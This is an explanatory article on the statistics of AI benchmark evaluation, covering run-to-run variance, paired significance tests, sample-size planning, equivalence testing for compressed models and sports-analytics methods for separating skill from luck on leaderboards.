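| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.77 |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.66 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.75 |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |

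For GPT-4o on level 3, about 70% of the variance comes from differences between runs, so repeating the runs reduces it substantially. For GPT-5 on level 1, repetition can remove at most 23% of the variance.

On level 3, GPT-5's run part is about twice as large as GPT-4o's, so its answers to the same question vary more. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is the more consistent agent there because they treat a higher intraclass correlation as a sign of consistency. GPT-5's correlation is higher because it solves some questions reliably and fails others, while GPT-4o fails almost all of them and so has a very small item part. The intraclass correlation is a good guide to how useful more runs would be, but a poor measure of consistency when two agents have very different accuracy.

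Estimating the correlation also takes several runs. On level 3, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.43 with two attempts per question and fell to 0.30 with 64. Averaging only two attempts leaves a lot of random variation, which makes the questions look more different from one another than they are.

One formula in the same paper counts repeated answers as extra items. For GPT-5 on 50 FRAMES questions with 64 attempts each, it would give a 95% margin of error of 1.5 points. The published margin is 8.5 points, which matches a calculation from the 50 per-question averages.

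### More variation than coin tosses

Statisticians often describe repeated runs with a binomial model, which treats each attempt at an item as a toss of the same weighted coin. In a common version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends on the gap between the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty. If that chance is 50%, the number of successes in five attempts should have a variance of 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25.

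Real results are more extreme than this model predicts. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek fitted it to results from AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The fit improved markedly when they let the chance of success vary around the value predicted from ability and difficulty. This extra variation is called overdispersion. If it produces a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at an item, for example, the variance of the number of successes in five attempts is 1.25 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 3.75, three times the binomial figure. Results of zero or five out of five then become much more common.

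*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rediscover known security flaws in software, found the same pattern. Allowing for overdispersion improved the statistical model's predictions by 155 units on a logarithmic scale, about seven times the standard error of the improvement.

Overdispersion hardly changed the order of the agents in Buran and Čadek's study, where the rankings from the two statistical models had a correlation of at least 0.995. But standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty, because each attempt at an item partly repeats the last and so adds less information than an independent attempt would. Standard errors calculated from each item's average score, as Miller recommends, already allow for this because they make no assumption about how ability and difficulty determine the chance of success.

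Those standard errors can still be too small if something affects many items in the same run, such as a search service that fails for an hour. The formula for K runs assumes that the marks vary independently, and Zhou and colleagues note that changes in a provider's service during testing would break a similar assumption in their analysis. A tester can check by comparing the standard deviation of whole-run scores with the predicted value, √(run part / n). If the observed value is clearly larger, something probably affected many items in the same run.

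### The spread over seeds as an error bar

Many papers run a model with several answer seeds and print the standard deviation of the scores after a ± sign. This measures only the variation between runs, though readers tend to take it as the full uncertainty in the model's score. If a fully deterministic model scored 60% on 30 items, its error bar would be zero, but the score would still have a standard error of 8.9 points as an estimate of the model's accuracy on items of that kind.

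Real models come close to this case. Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times at temperature 0 on *VANTAGE-Bench*, which tests how well models understand footage from fixed cameras. They compared the spread in its scores with the error from the choice of items. The last column below converts their 95% margins into standard errors.

| Task | Items | Standard deviation over seeds | Standard error from items |
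|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an event occurred | 163 | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| Answering questions about a video | 1,195 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| Pointing to an object | 1,005 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Describing and timing events | 104 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Tracking an object | 200 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

The error from the choice of test items is 3.6 to 15 times the spread in scores across random seeds. Bhat and colleagues therefore warn against using the spread across seeds to judge whether two models differ.

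The mistake gets worse if the researcher divides the standard deviation between runs by the square root of the number of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 in the ten-run tests, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Dividing by √10 gives 1.5 points. But the standard error of a single run on 30 items is √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or 8.3 points, and removing the variance between runs leaves √(8.3² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points from the choice of items. The standard error of the ten-run average is therefore √(6.7² + 1.5²) = 6.9 points, more than four times the 1.5 points calculated from the runs alone.

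The spread over seeds is the right basis for an error bar when the claim is only about the items in the benchmark. In the LeetCode study, the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash's average was 4.4 points wide for the benchmark's 99 problems and 13.3 points wide for similar problems in general.

### Dividing a budget between items and runs

If a tester can afford B answers in total, n items with K runs each use up nK = B of them. Substituting this into the formula for the variance gives

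variance of the score = item part / n + run part / B

The budget fixes the second term, so only more items can lower the variance. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 answers in which the item part of the variance is five times the run part. Using 100 items with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using ten items with 40 runs each. By the same formula, 400 items with one run each would cut it by a further 47%. For a claim about items of this kind, a tester should run every available item once before running any item twice.

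When no more test items are available, only further runs can make the score more precise. The number of runs worth doing depends on the ratio of the variance between runs to the variance between items. About ten times as many runs as that ratio brings the standard error within 5% of the lowest value that repetition can reach. Zhou and colleagues put the ratio at 0.28 for the LeetCode problems, so three runs are enough. In Miller's example the ratio is 2, so 20 runs are needed.

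A small pilot with two or three runs per item gives a rough estimate of the ratio. For each item, the tester multiplies the share of its K runs that succeeded by the share that failed, then multiplies the result by K/(K − 1) to correct for the small number of runs. The average of these values over all items estimates the run part. To estimate the item part, the tester takes the variance across items of the share of runs that succeeded and subtracts the run part divided by K.

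The calculation changes when the tester has to write new items, because a good item costs far more than an answer. If a new item costs c times as much as one answer, the number of runs per item that gives the smallest error for the money is

K = √(c × run part / item part)

With the LeetCode ratio of 0.28, one run per item is best when a new problem costs about as much as 3.5 answers, and five runs are best when it costs about as much as 88. The tester does not need to know the cost exactly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a tester who planned five runs based on the 88-answer figure would get an interval only 1.3% wider than the narrowest possible if problems turned out to cost ten times as much, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

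## Telling two models apart

Treating two models as tied whenever their error bars overlap is too strict a test. Many readers apply it because leaderboards that show uncertainty usually print a separate error bar for each model's score. Suppose both scores have a standard error of s. Each 95% bar extends 1.96s on either side of the score, so the bars separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. A gap that large rarely arises by chance, because one score usually has to be much too high while the other is much too low.

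A test for a difference between two models uses the standard error of the gap between their scores. The variances of two independent scores add, so if each score has a standard error of s, the gap has a standard error of √2 × s and is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s. A reader who waits for the 95% error bars to separate will wrongly declare a difference between equally good models about 0.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%, but will also miss many real differences. With 500 items and scores near 75%, the bars overlap until the gap reaches 7.6 points, although a gap of 5.4 points is already significant.

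Even 5.4 points is more than necessary if both models answered the same items.

### Comparing answers item by item

A benchmark that happens to contain many hard items lowers both models' scores and has much less effect on the gap between them. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. The tester subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each item, then calculates the standard error of the average difference. Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation r between the two models' marks:

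standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If the models tend to fail the same items, r is positive and the standard error of the gap shrinks. When r is 0.5 and the two scores have equal standard errors, the gap has the same standard error as a single score.

If items are marked right or wrong, the tester needs only four counts. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 items once, and A scores 68% while B scores 78%.

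| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 64 | 4 |
| A wrong | 14 | 18 |

The error bars run from 58.9% to 77.1% for A and from 69.9% to 86.1% for B, so they overlap. If the scores are independent, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 6.2 points, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time.

The paired comparison gives a clearer answer. The models got the same result on 82 items, so those items provide no evidence about which is better. They disagreed on the other 18, and B won 14 of those. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and 18 tosses split 14 to 4 or more unevenly only 3.1% of the time. B's lead is therefore significant. This calculation is called the sign test, and for right-or-wrong items it is the exact form of McNemar's 1947 test.

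As a rough approximation, the lead, counted in items, must exceed 1.96 times the square root of the number of disagreements. With 18 disagreements, the threshold is 1.96 × √18 = 8.3 items, and B leads by 10.

The sign test also means that when each model answers every item once, a lead of fewer than six items is never significant at the 5% level, however long the benchmark. If two models were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the same model 6.3% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. On the 30 problems of the AIME, a six-item lead is 20 percentage points.

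Pairing helps most when the two models are nearly identical. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided McNemar's test to check whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. One such method is quantization, which stores the numbers inside a model less precisely. A partly quantized version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.79 points lower than the original across several benchmarks. That drop is hard to distinguish from noise if the scores are treated as independent, but under the paired test, chance alone would produce such a result only about once in 59,000 times.

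In a typical case, a model and its optimized version might each score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the items. The variance of the difference on one item is then about 0.10. Adding the two models' separate variances would give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which overstates the standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

### The sample-size formula

The paired test assesses a gap after the models have answered, but benchmark designers need to know beforehand how small a gap their benchmark could detect. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a true gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest true gap that a benchmark will detect with that probability is its minimum detectable difference.

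To be significant, an observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is δ, the observed gap will be larger than δ minus 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. The power is therefore 80% when δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing out the standard error and solving for the number of items gives Miller's formula:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)²(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

- n is the number of independent items. If the items are clustered, it is the effective number.
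- δ is the true gap as a fraction, so 3 points is 0.03.
- α is the accepted risk of declaring a difference between equally good models. For the usual 5%, z_α/2 is 1.96.
- β is the accepted risk of missing a true gap of size δ. For 80% power it is 20%, and z_β is 0.84.
- ω² is the paired item part of the variance. On each item, take A's chance of success minus B's. The variance of this difference across items is ω², which is small when both models find the same items hard.
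- σ_A² and σ_B² are the run parts for the two models, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs.

Miller works through an example with a 3-point gap, ω² = 1/9 and no run-to-run variance. The formula gives 2.80² × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 items, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions.

Leaving out run-to-run variance is correct when the score is the model's probability of the right answer, as Miller assumes here, but not when a tester marks written answers right or wrong. In Miller's example of repeated runs, this variance is 1/6 for each model. With one run per model, the total variance therefore rises from 1/9 to 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 4/9, and the number of items needed rises from 969 to about 3,900. With ten runs per model, about 1,260 items would be enough.

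The value of 1/9 also appears to be an arithmetic error. Miller derives it from two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and are correlated at 0.5, but these figures give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. The corrected counts are about 730 items without run-to-run variance and about 3,600 with it.

### Wang's all-pairs study

A tester rarely knows ω² and the run parts in advance. Sida Wang of Meta measured them in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (first posted in December 2025 and since revised), using millions of answers to individual items across many benchmarks. For every pair of models on a benchmark, Wang calculated the standard error of the gap from the item-by-item results. Where the models had answered each item several times, Wang also separated the item part from the run part.

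The standard error of the gap turned out to be predictable. For models with similar scores, it is close to the standard error of a single score:

standard error of the gap ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n)

The study's companion website reports average standard errors on two sets of programming tasks, based on versions of models saved during training. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the average was 2.2 points for one model's score and 1.9 for the gap between two models' scores. On the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, it was 1.6 points for a score and 1.5 for a gap. A lead is therefore roughly significant if it exceeds the 95% margin of error for one score.

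Wang attributes this to the similarity of current models, which developers train on similar data with similar methods. Suppose two models have the same chance of solving any given item, and this chance is close to 0 or 1 for most items. Differences in item difficulty then cancel out of the gap between their scores, but each model's run-to-run variance remains. For the difficulty distribution that Wang found to fit the data well, these two variances add up to p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single model's mark.

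The rule is less accurate on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, because the standard error there is closer to the value for independent scores. It can overstate the error when a model is compared with its compressed copy. Kübler and colleagues' typical figures give a variance of 0.10 for such a pair, while the rule gives 0.25. Wang tested the rule only on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers and did not correct for clustering.

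The study's other main result is that run-to-run variance usually matters more than the choice of items in a paired comparison. Pairing removes most of the variance from item choice, because the same items are hard for both models. It cannot remove the run-to-run variance, because each model's random variation is independent of the other's. On MATH-500, where the models answered each problem about 1,000 times, the standard error from item choice was typically less than half the standard error from run-to-run variation.

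Repeated runs are therefore more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. Wang illustrates this with a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 tasks. The last column of the table gives the minimum detectable difference at 80% power for each standard error.

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 5.5 points | 11 points | 15 points |
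| Unpaired, many runs | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

Wang found a similar benefit when comparing two models trained from the same starting point. One was ahead on SWE-bench Verified throughout training. With one answer per task, its lead in a paired comparison was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging each task's results over five successive saved versions raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

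The relative size of the two parts depends on the temperature setting. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the run part was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and the item part was larger at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

With enough runs, even a difference too small to matter becomes statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 61% chance. Many runs would show that the second is better, but both could reach nearly 100% by answering each question repeatedly and choosing the most common answer.

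### Items needed for a given gap

Putting Wang's rule into the sample-size formula gives n = 7.85 × p(1 − p)/δ². The table shows the values of n at 80% power for two models that each answer the same items once.

| True gap | Items at 50% accuracy | Items at 75% accuracy | Items at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 150 | 70 |
| 5 points | 780 | 590 | 280 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 1,640 | 790 |
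| 2 points | 4,910 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 14,700 | 7,060 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of items needed to tell them apart. If the models answered different sets of items, each set would need to be twice as large.

In June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 77.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview (R&D World, 2026). Detecting this 2.5-point gap at the models' average accuracy of 79% requires about 2,080 tasks, but the benchmark has only 731. Its minimum detectable difference at this accuracy is 4.2 points.

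If each model attempted every task once, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 5.4 points, so the lead is not significant. Allowing for clustering by software project would widen the interval. The published table does not give the number of runs. If the scores are averages over several runs, the standard error is smaller and the lead may well be significant. Mythos 5's 11.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2%, is about seven standard errors and is not in doubt.

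An analyst can combine results from several benchmarks to detect a difference that is not significant on any one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Mythos Preview 93.9%, a lead of about 1.6 standard errors. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos 5 leads by about 1.7 standard errors. One method that Wang describes is to add these figures and divide by the square root of the number of benchmarks, which gives (1.6 + 1.7)/√2 = 2.3. The combined lead is significant, although neither lead is significant alone. This method is only fair if the analyst chooses the benchmarks before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the analyst could leave out a result such as the one for OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, where the same table shows Mythos Preview slightly ahead, by 85.4% to 85.0%.

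### Tests with too few items

Researchers have known for years that many language benchmarks are too small for the comparisons made with them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration. It estimated the minimum detectable difference for tasks in GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tests, and compared it with the average improvement reported in papers claiming a new best result.

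| Task | Items | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

On the three smallest tasks, the typical improvement was much smaller than the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements they examined came from comparisons with adequate statistical power.

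Low power also makes significant results overstate the gap between models. In one of their examples, a new model is truly 2 points better than an old one, and the two get the same result on 90% of items. With 500 items, the power is only about 25%. An observed lead of 2 points would not be significant, so only leads inflated by chance reach significance, and they overstate the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

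The problem persists on more recent leaderboards. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the Open LLM Leaderboard had too few items to compare 11 of 40 pairs of models with 80% power. MMLU-Pro had too few for four of the nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten, or six after allowing for clustering by subject. Kotawala also warns that a common shortcut, multiplying the sample size from a calculator for independent samples by one minus the correlation, can be wrong by about a factor of two for close comparisons.

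Benchmark developers can help by publishing the minimum detectable difference. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) did so for the 35 medical benchmarks in their MedHELM collection, averaging over pairs of the nine models they tested. The values range from 0.7 points for summarizing doctor-patient conversations to 9.2 points for detecting racial bias in medical answers. A 5-point lead is therefore strong evidence on some of these benchmarks and weak evidence on others.

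### Why a non-significant gap does not show equality

If a test finds no significant gap between two models, they may be equally good, or the test may have too few items to show which is better. The interval for the gap between the two Mythos models includes zero but also a 5-point advantage for Mythos 5. On a very small benchmark, almost any two models would show no significant gap.

To show that two models are practically equal, a tester must first declare a margin, the largest gap that would not matter. The usual method is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, one test must rule out that the new model is worse by 2 points or more, and the other that it is better by 2 points or more. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −2 and +2. For the Mythos models, that interval runs from about 0 to 5 points, so the SWE-bench Pro scores cannot establish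 equality within 2 points.

Developers often claim that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates how many items such claims require. The number depends on how often the two models get different results on the same item, which Singh measured in 1,707 public comparisons, each of one compressed model with its original on one task. The third column below gives Singh's item counts for a margin of 2 points.

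| Benchmark | Typical share of items with different results | Singh's item count | Items for an 80% chance that both tests succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The last column corrects what seems to be an error in the planning formula. Singh says the counts give 80% power when the two models are truly equal. But at those counts, each of the two tests fails 20% of the time, and both have to succeed, so the chance of certifying equality is only about 60%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 39% more items.

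Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. For MMLU, Singh's count rises from 2,164 items at 2 points to 8,656 at 1 point, or from 3,000 to about 12,000 after the correction. MMLU has 14,042 questions, just enough for a 1-point margin. All these counts assume that the true gap is zero, and any real difference would increase them. A harder benchmark can need fewer items. Models score lower on GPQA than on MMLU, but compression changes fewer of their results, so GPQA needs only about a third as many items.

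Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None came with a margin declared in advance or the item-by-item results a reader would need to run the paired test. Five came with too little information to assess numerically. The audit does not show that the claims are false, and Singh expects several are true.

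Of 309 comparisons of compressed Llama 3.1 models published by one vendor, 78% neither showed a significant difference nor supported equality within 2 points. Another 17% supported equality within that margin, and 6% showed a significant difference.

Two models with equal accuracy can also behave differently. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model's score was identical to the original's, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. In the most extreme case, compression changed 17% of the answers from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. A company that relies on a model for particular tasks could notice those changes even though the score was the same.

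## Separating skill from luck across a group of models

A leaderboard of 30 models contains 435 pairs, and testing every pair does not show how much the leaderboard as a whole reflects ability. Sports analysts answer this question for a league by measuring how widely the teams' records vary, then calculating how widely they would vary by chance if all the teams were equally good. The spread beyond that is their estimate of the real differences between teams.

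Luck alone produces a convincing league table. Birnbaum (2005), in *Which Great Teams Were Just Lucky?*, suggests flipping a coin 162 times, once for each game in a major-league baseball season, and counting heads as wins. The average is 81 wins, but one coin might finish with 85 and another with 69. Ranking thirty coins this way would produce a first place and a last place, although no coin is better than another.

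### Observed variance, skill variance and luck variance

Let x be the share of its games that a team wins. It is the sum of the team's true talent T, the share it would win over endless games, and luck e, which averages zero. The variance of a sum is

var(x) = var(T) + var(e) + 2 cov(T, e)

The last term, the covariance, measures whether talent and luck go together. If good teams are no luckier than bad ones, it is zero, which leaves

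observed variance = skill variance + luck variance

The league table gives the observed variance. The luck variance is the square of the standard error of a proportion, p(1 − p)/n, where p is now the team's chance of winning a game and n is the number of games. The average team wins half its games, so analysts use 0.25/n for every team. This is a small simplification, since a team that wins 60% of its games has 96% as much luck variance as an average one. Nobody can observe the skill variance directly, so analysts get it by subtracting the luck variance from the observed variance.

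Birnbaum's collection *Randomness* credits the method to a baseball analyst who writes as Tom Tango. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces Birnbaum's account of the baseball case. Among major-league teams up to 2009 that played at least 160 games, the winning percentages had a standard deviation of 0.070, or about 11 wins a season. Over 162 games, luck has a standard deviation of √(0.25/162) = 0.039, or about 6 wins. The spread of talent is therefore

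√(0.070² − 0.039²) = 0.058

The subtraction has to be done on variances. Subtracting the standard deviations directly would give only 0.031. About 69% of the observed variance comes from skill.

The skill variance stays the same however many games the teams play, while the luck variance shrinks as games accumulate. The two are equal when 0.25/n = 0.058², which gives n = 0.25/0.058², or about 74 games. This is the break-even count. Before it, the table reflects luck more than skill, and after it the reverse. The share of the observed variance that is skill after n games follows from the same figures:

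skill share = 0.058² / (0.058² + 0.25/n) = n / (n + 74)

| Games played | Skill share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 8 | 10% |
| 16 | 18% |
| 74 | 50% |
| 162 | 69% |
| 666 | 90% |

For a test of n items with a break-even count of c, the share is n/(n + c). Test theorists call this share reliability. Reaching 80% takes four times the break-even count, and reaching 90% takes nine times.

Palmer (2017), in *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, checked the luck term by simulating 1,000 seasons in which a coin flip decided every game. The teams' win totals had a standard deviation of 6.35, close to the 6.36 given by the formula. Palmer then split the real records by decade. From 1901 to 1910, the spread of talent was 15.3 wins, which implies a break-even count of about 23 games. From 2011 to 2016, it was 8.9 wins, which implies about 83. The count more than tripled because the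 teams had become more evenly matched, not because individual games had become more random.

### Regression to the mean

The skill share can also be used to estimate a team's talent from its record. If 69% of the variance is skill, then on average 69% of a team's distance from the league average is skill, so the best estimate of its talent is 69% as far from the average as its record. A team with 100 wins and 62 losses has a winning percentage of 0.617, which is 0.117 above average. Its estimated talent is 69% of that above average, or 0.581, and a team with that talent would normally win 94 games.

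Tango makes the same adjustment by adding 74 average games, 37 wins and 37 losses, to the team's record. The 100–62 team becomes 137–99, or 0.581. A team that starts the season with 2 wins and 6 losses becomes 39–43, or 0.476, which is only slightly below average. The number of added games is the same whether the team has played 8 games or 162. Birnbaum doubted this at first, but it can be proved with algebra.

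A reader of Gelman's blog offered a shorter explanation. A team's talent can be estimated from its own record, with an error variance of 0.25/n, or from the league average, with an error variance of 0.058². The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, so the weights are in the ratio n/0.25 to 1/0.058², or n to 74.

Statisticians call the pull towards the average regression to the mean, and the adjustment that allows for it shrinkage. The lecture notes *regression to the mean* give the general formula:

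estimate = (n × observed average + c × group average) / (n + c)

Other fields found the same formula independently. Actuaries use it to decide how heavily to weigh one customer's claims history against that of the customer's whole group. Gelman recognises it as a simple case of hierarchical Bayesian modelling, in which data from the whole group help to estimate each member's value.

Palmer tested the size of the adjustment by comparing simulated teams with real ones. In simulated leagues with a talent spread of 9 wins, teams that won 89 to 91 games had an average true strength of 86.5 wins. Real teams with those records since 1901 averaged 86.6 wins the following season. For teams that won 59 to 61 games, average true strength in the simulation was 67.4 wins, and real teams averaged 67.5 wins the following season.

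Luck probably explains only part of this regression, although Palmer attributes all of it to luck. Over the full period, the spread of talent averaged about 11 wins, not 9, and at that spread a 90-win team has a true strength of about 88 wins. Real changes in the teams between seasons probably caused the extra drop of about one win.

The group average is the right target only if nothing else is known about the competitor. In *How much of an NBA team's won-loss record is from skill*, Gelman found that teams' winning percentages after about 30 games of a season had a standard deviation of 0.18, whereas luck alone would have produced 0.09. Skill variance is therefore three times luck variance. Gelman calls skill four times as important as luck, but his figure is the ratio of total variance to luck variance. The break-even count, at which skill and luck variance are equal, is about 10 games.

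Bookmakers' forecasts for the rest of that season gave about 65% of the weight to their preseason forecast and 35% to the team's record so far. The preseason forecast was therefore worth about 56 games of evidence, compared with about 10 for the league average. Estimates should be pulled much more strongly toward a forecast specific to each competitor than toward a group average, because the specific forecast already contains most of the information the games would provide. For a new AI model, results on other benchmarks could serve as the preseason forecast.

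### What the method found in sport

Palmer's figures for three sports show how the spread of talent and the length of the season combine. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Sport | Games in a season | Talent spread (winning percentage) | Break-even games | Skill share after a season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, 2010–2016 | 82 | 0.15 | 11 | 87% |
| American football, 2010–2015 | 16 | 0.15 | 12 | 58% |
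| Baseball, 2011–2016 | 162 | 0.055 | 83 | 66% |

Talent varies as much among football teams as among basketball teams, but the football season is so short that luck accounts for over 40% of the variance in the final standings. Baseball teams are evenly matched, and their long season only partly makes up for this.

Winning percentages are a poor basis for comparing leagues because season lengths and schedules differ. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2018), in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, instead estimated team strength from betting odds on individual games between 2006 and 2016. They then simulated games between randomly chosen teams with no home advantage. The better team's median chance of winning was 67% in basketball, 64% in football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball. Each round of baseball's playoffs would have to be a series of about 75 games to favour the strongest teams as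 much as basketball's playoffs do.

Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, turned the identity into a test of whether skill matters at all. Their skill coefficient is the skill share under another name:

skill coefficient = (observed variance − luck variance) / observed variance

Even a league of equally skilled teams will rarely have a coefficient of exactly zero, so the researchers simulated each season's schedule many times with equally skilled teams and recorded the range of coefficients that chance produced. They did this for 1,503 seasons in 84 countries. Every basketball season and over 99% of volleyball seasons had more spread than chance could explain. Chance could account for the spread in about 18% of handball seasons and 7% of soccer seasons.

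A high coefficient can come from a few extreme teams. In Spain's top soccer division, the coefficient was about 0.80. Aoki and colleagues removed the team furthest from the average, recalculated, and repeated this until the remaining results looked like chance. On average, they removed 3.2 of the 20 teams. They removed Real Madrid in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. This procedure probably makes the remaining teams look more equal than they are, because choosing teams by their results removes some of the luckiest and unluckiest along with the best and worst. Still, a coefficient for the whole table gives little assurance about the order of the teams in the middle.

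The coefficient can also be negative. It was −1.93 for Algeria's 2014–15 soccer season, which means the teams' points varied only about a third as much as they would have by luck alone. Something other than independent luck affected the results, but Aoki and colleagues could not establish what.

The same calculation works for individual players. Franks, D'Amour and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analytics*, applied it to 70 basketball statistics and called the skill share "discrimination". They estimated the luck variance by resampling each team's games. Three-point shooting percentage did worst, with chance accounting for more than half of the variation between players within a season. They suggest this is because players' true percentages are very close together. Shrinking each player's percentage towards their career average made the statistic better at telling players apart and more consistent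 from season to season.

Franks and colleagues also warn that the results depend on who is in the group. Rebounds and blocked shots separate basketball players very well, largely because tall players get more of both, but they separate centres from one another much less well. A high skill share also doesn't make a statistic valid. For example, the postal code of a player's birthplace would discriminate perfectly but be worthless for picking a team.

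Brill and Wyner (2025), in *Putting Skill as Nearly Indistinguishable from Noise*, analysed 553 golfer-seasons (one golfer in one season) from the 2015 and 2017 PGA Tours. For each hole, they measured how many strokes a golfer gained on an average professional in driving, approach shots and putting. They estimated the spread of skill in each, shrank every golfer's average accordingly, and tested which golfers differed from the average, correcting for the 553 simultaneous tests. Allowing up to 10% of the findings to be false, they identified 259 golfer-seasons as different from the average in driving, 72 in approach shots and three in putting.

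| Golfer | Part of the game | Holes | Observed gain per hole | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Johnson, 2017 | Driving | 1,062 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| Rickie Fowler, 2017 | Putting | 1,136 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| Cameron Smith, 2015 | Putting | 470 | 0.058 | 0.029 |

Shrinkage hardly changes Johnson's driving average but halves Smith's putting average. Smith's observed putting average was better than Fowler's, but Fowler has the higher estimate because his average is based on more than twice as many holes. Shrinkage can change the order only when competitors have different amounts of data or are shrunk towards different targets. On a benchmark where every model answers every item, shrinking all the scores towards one average narrows the gaps but doesn't change the ranking.

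Golfers do still differ in putting skill. The shrinkage for the best putters implies a break-even count of roughly 420 to 510 holes. The average golfer in the study played about 900 holes in a season, so skill accounts for around two thirds of the variance in putting, about the same share as in a baseball season. Brill and Wyner estimate that good putters (at the 95th percentile) gain 3.1 strokes per tournament on poor ones (at the 5th), compared with 8.3 strokes for driving. Yet only three golfer-seasons were clearly different from average. Skill can explain most of the spread across a group, whether of golfers or models, even when hardly any member is clearly different from average.

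### A hypothetical leaderboard

The method applies to a benchmark with items in place of games and scores in place of winning percentages. In an invented example, a benchmark has 500 items and the models average about 75%. If each model answers every item once, the luck variance is 0.75 × 0.25/500, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points. In the same example, the models' scores have a standard deviation of 5.4 points on a leaderboard that covers a wide field and 2.2 points on one that covers only closely matched models.

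| | Wide field | Close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed spread | 5.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Luck spread | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Skill spread | 5.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Skill share of the variance | 87% | 23% |
| Break-even count | 74 items | 1,700 items |
| Items for an 80% skill share | 300 | 6,900 |

The break-even count is 0.75 × 0.25 divided by the skill variance. The same 500 items are ample for the wide field but far too few for the close rivals. On those items, a model that scores 3 points above the wide field's average is probably about 2.6 points better than that average. A model with the same lead among the close rivals is probably only about 0.7 points better than their average.

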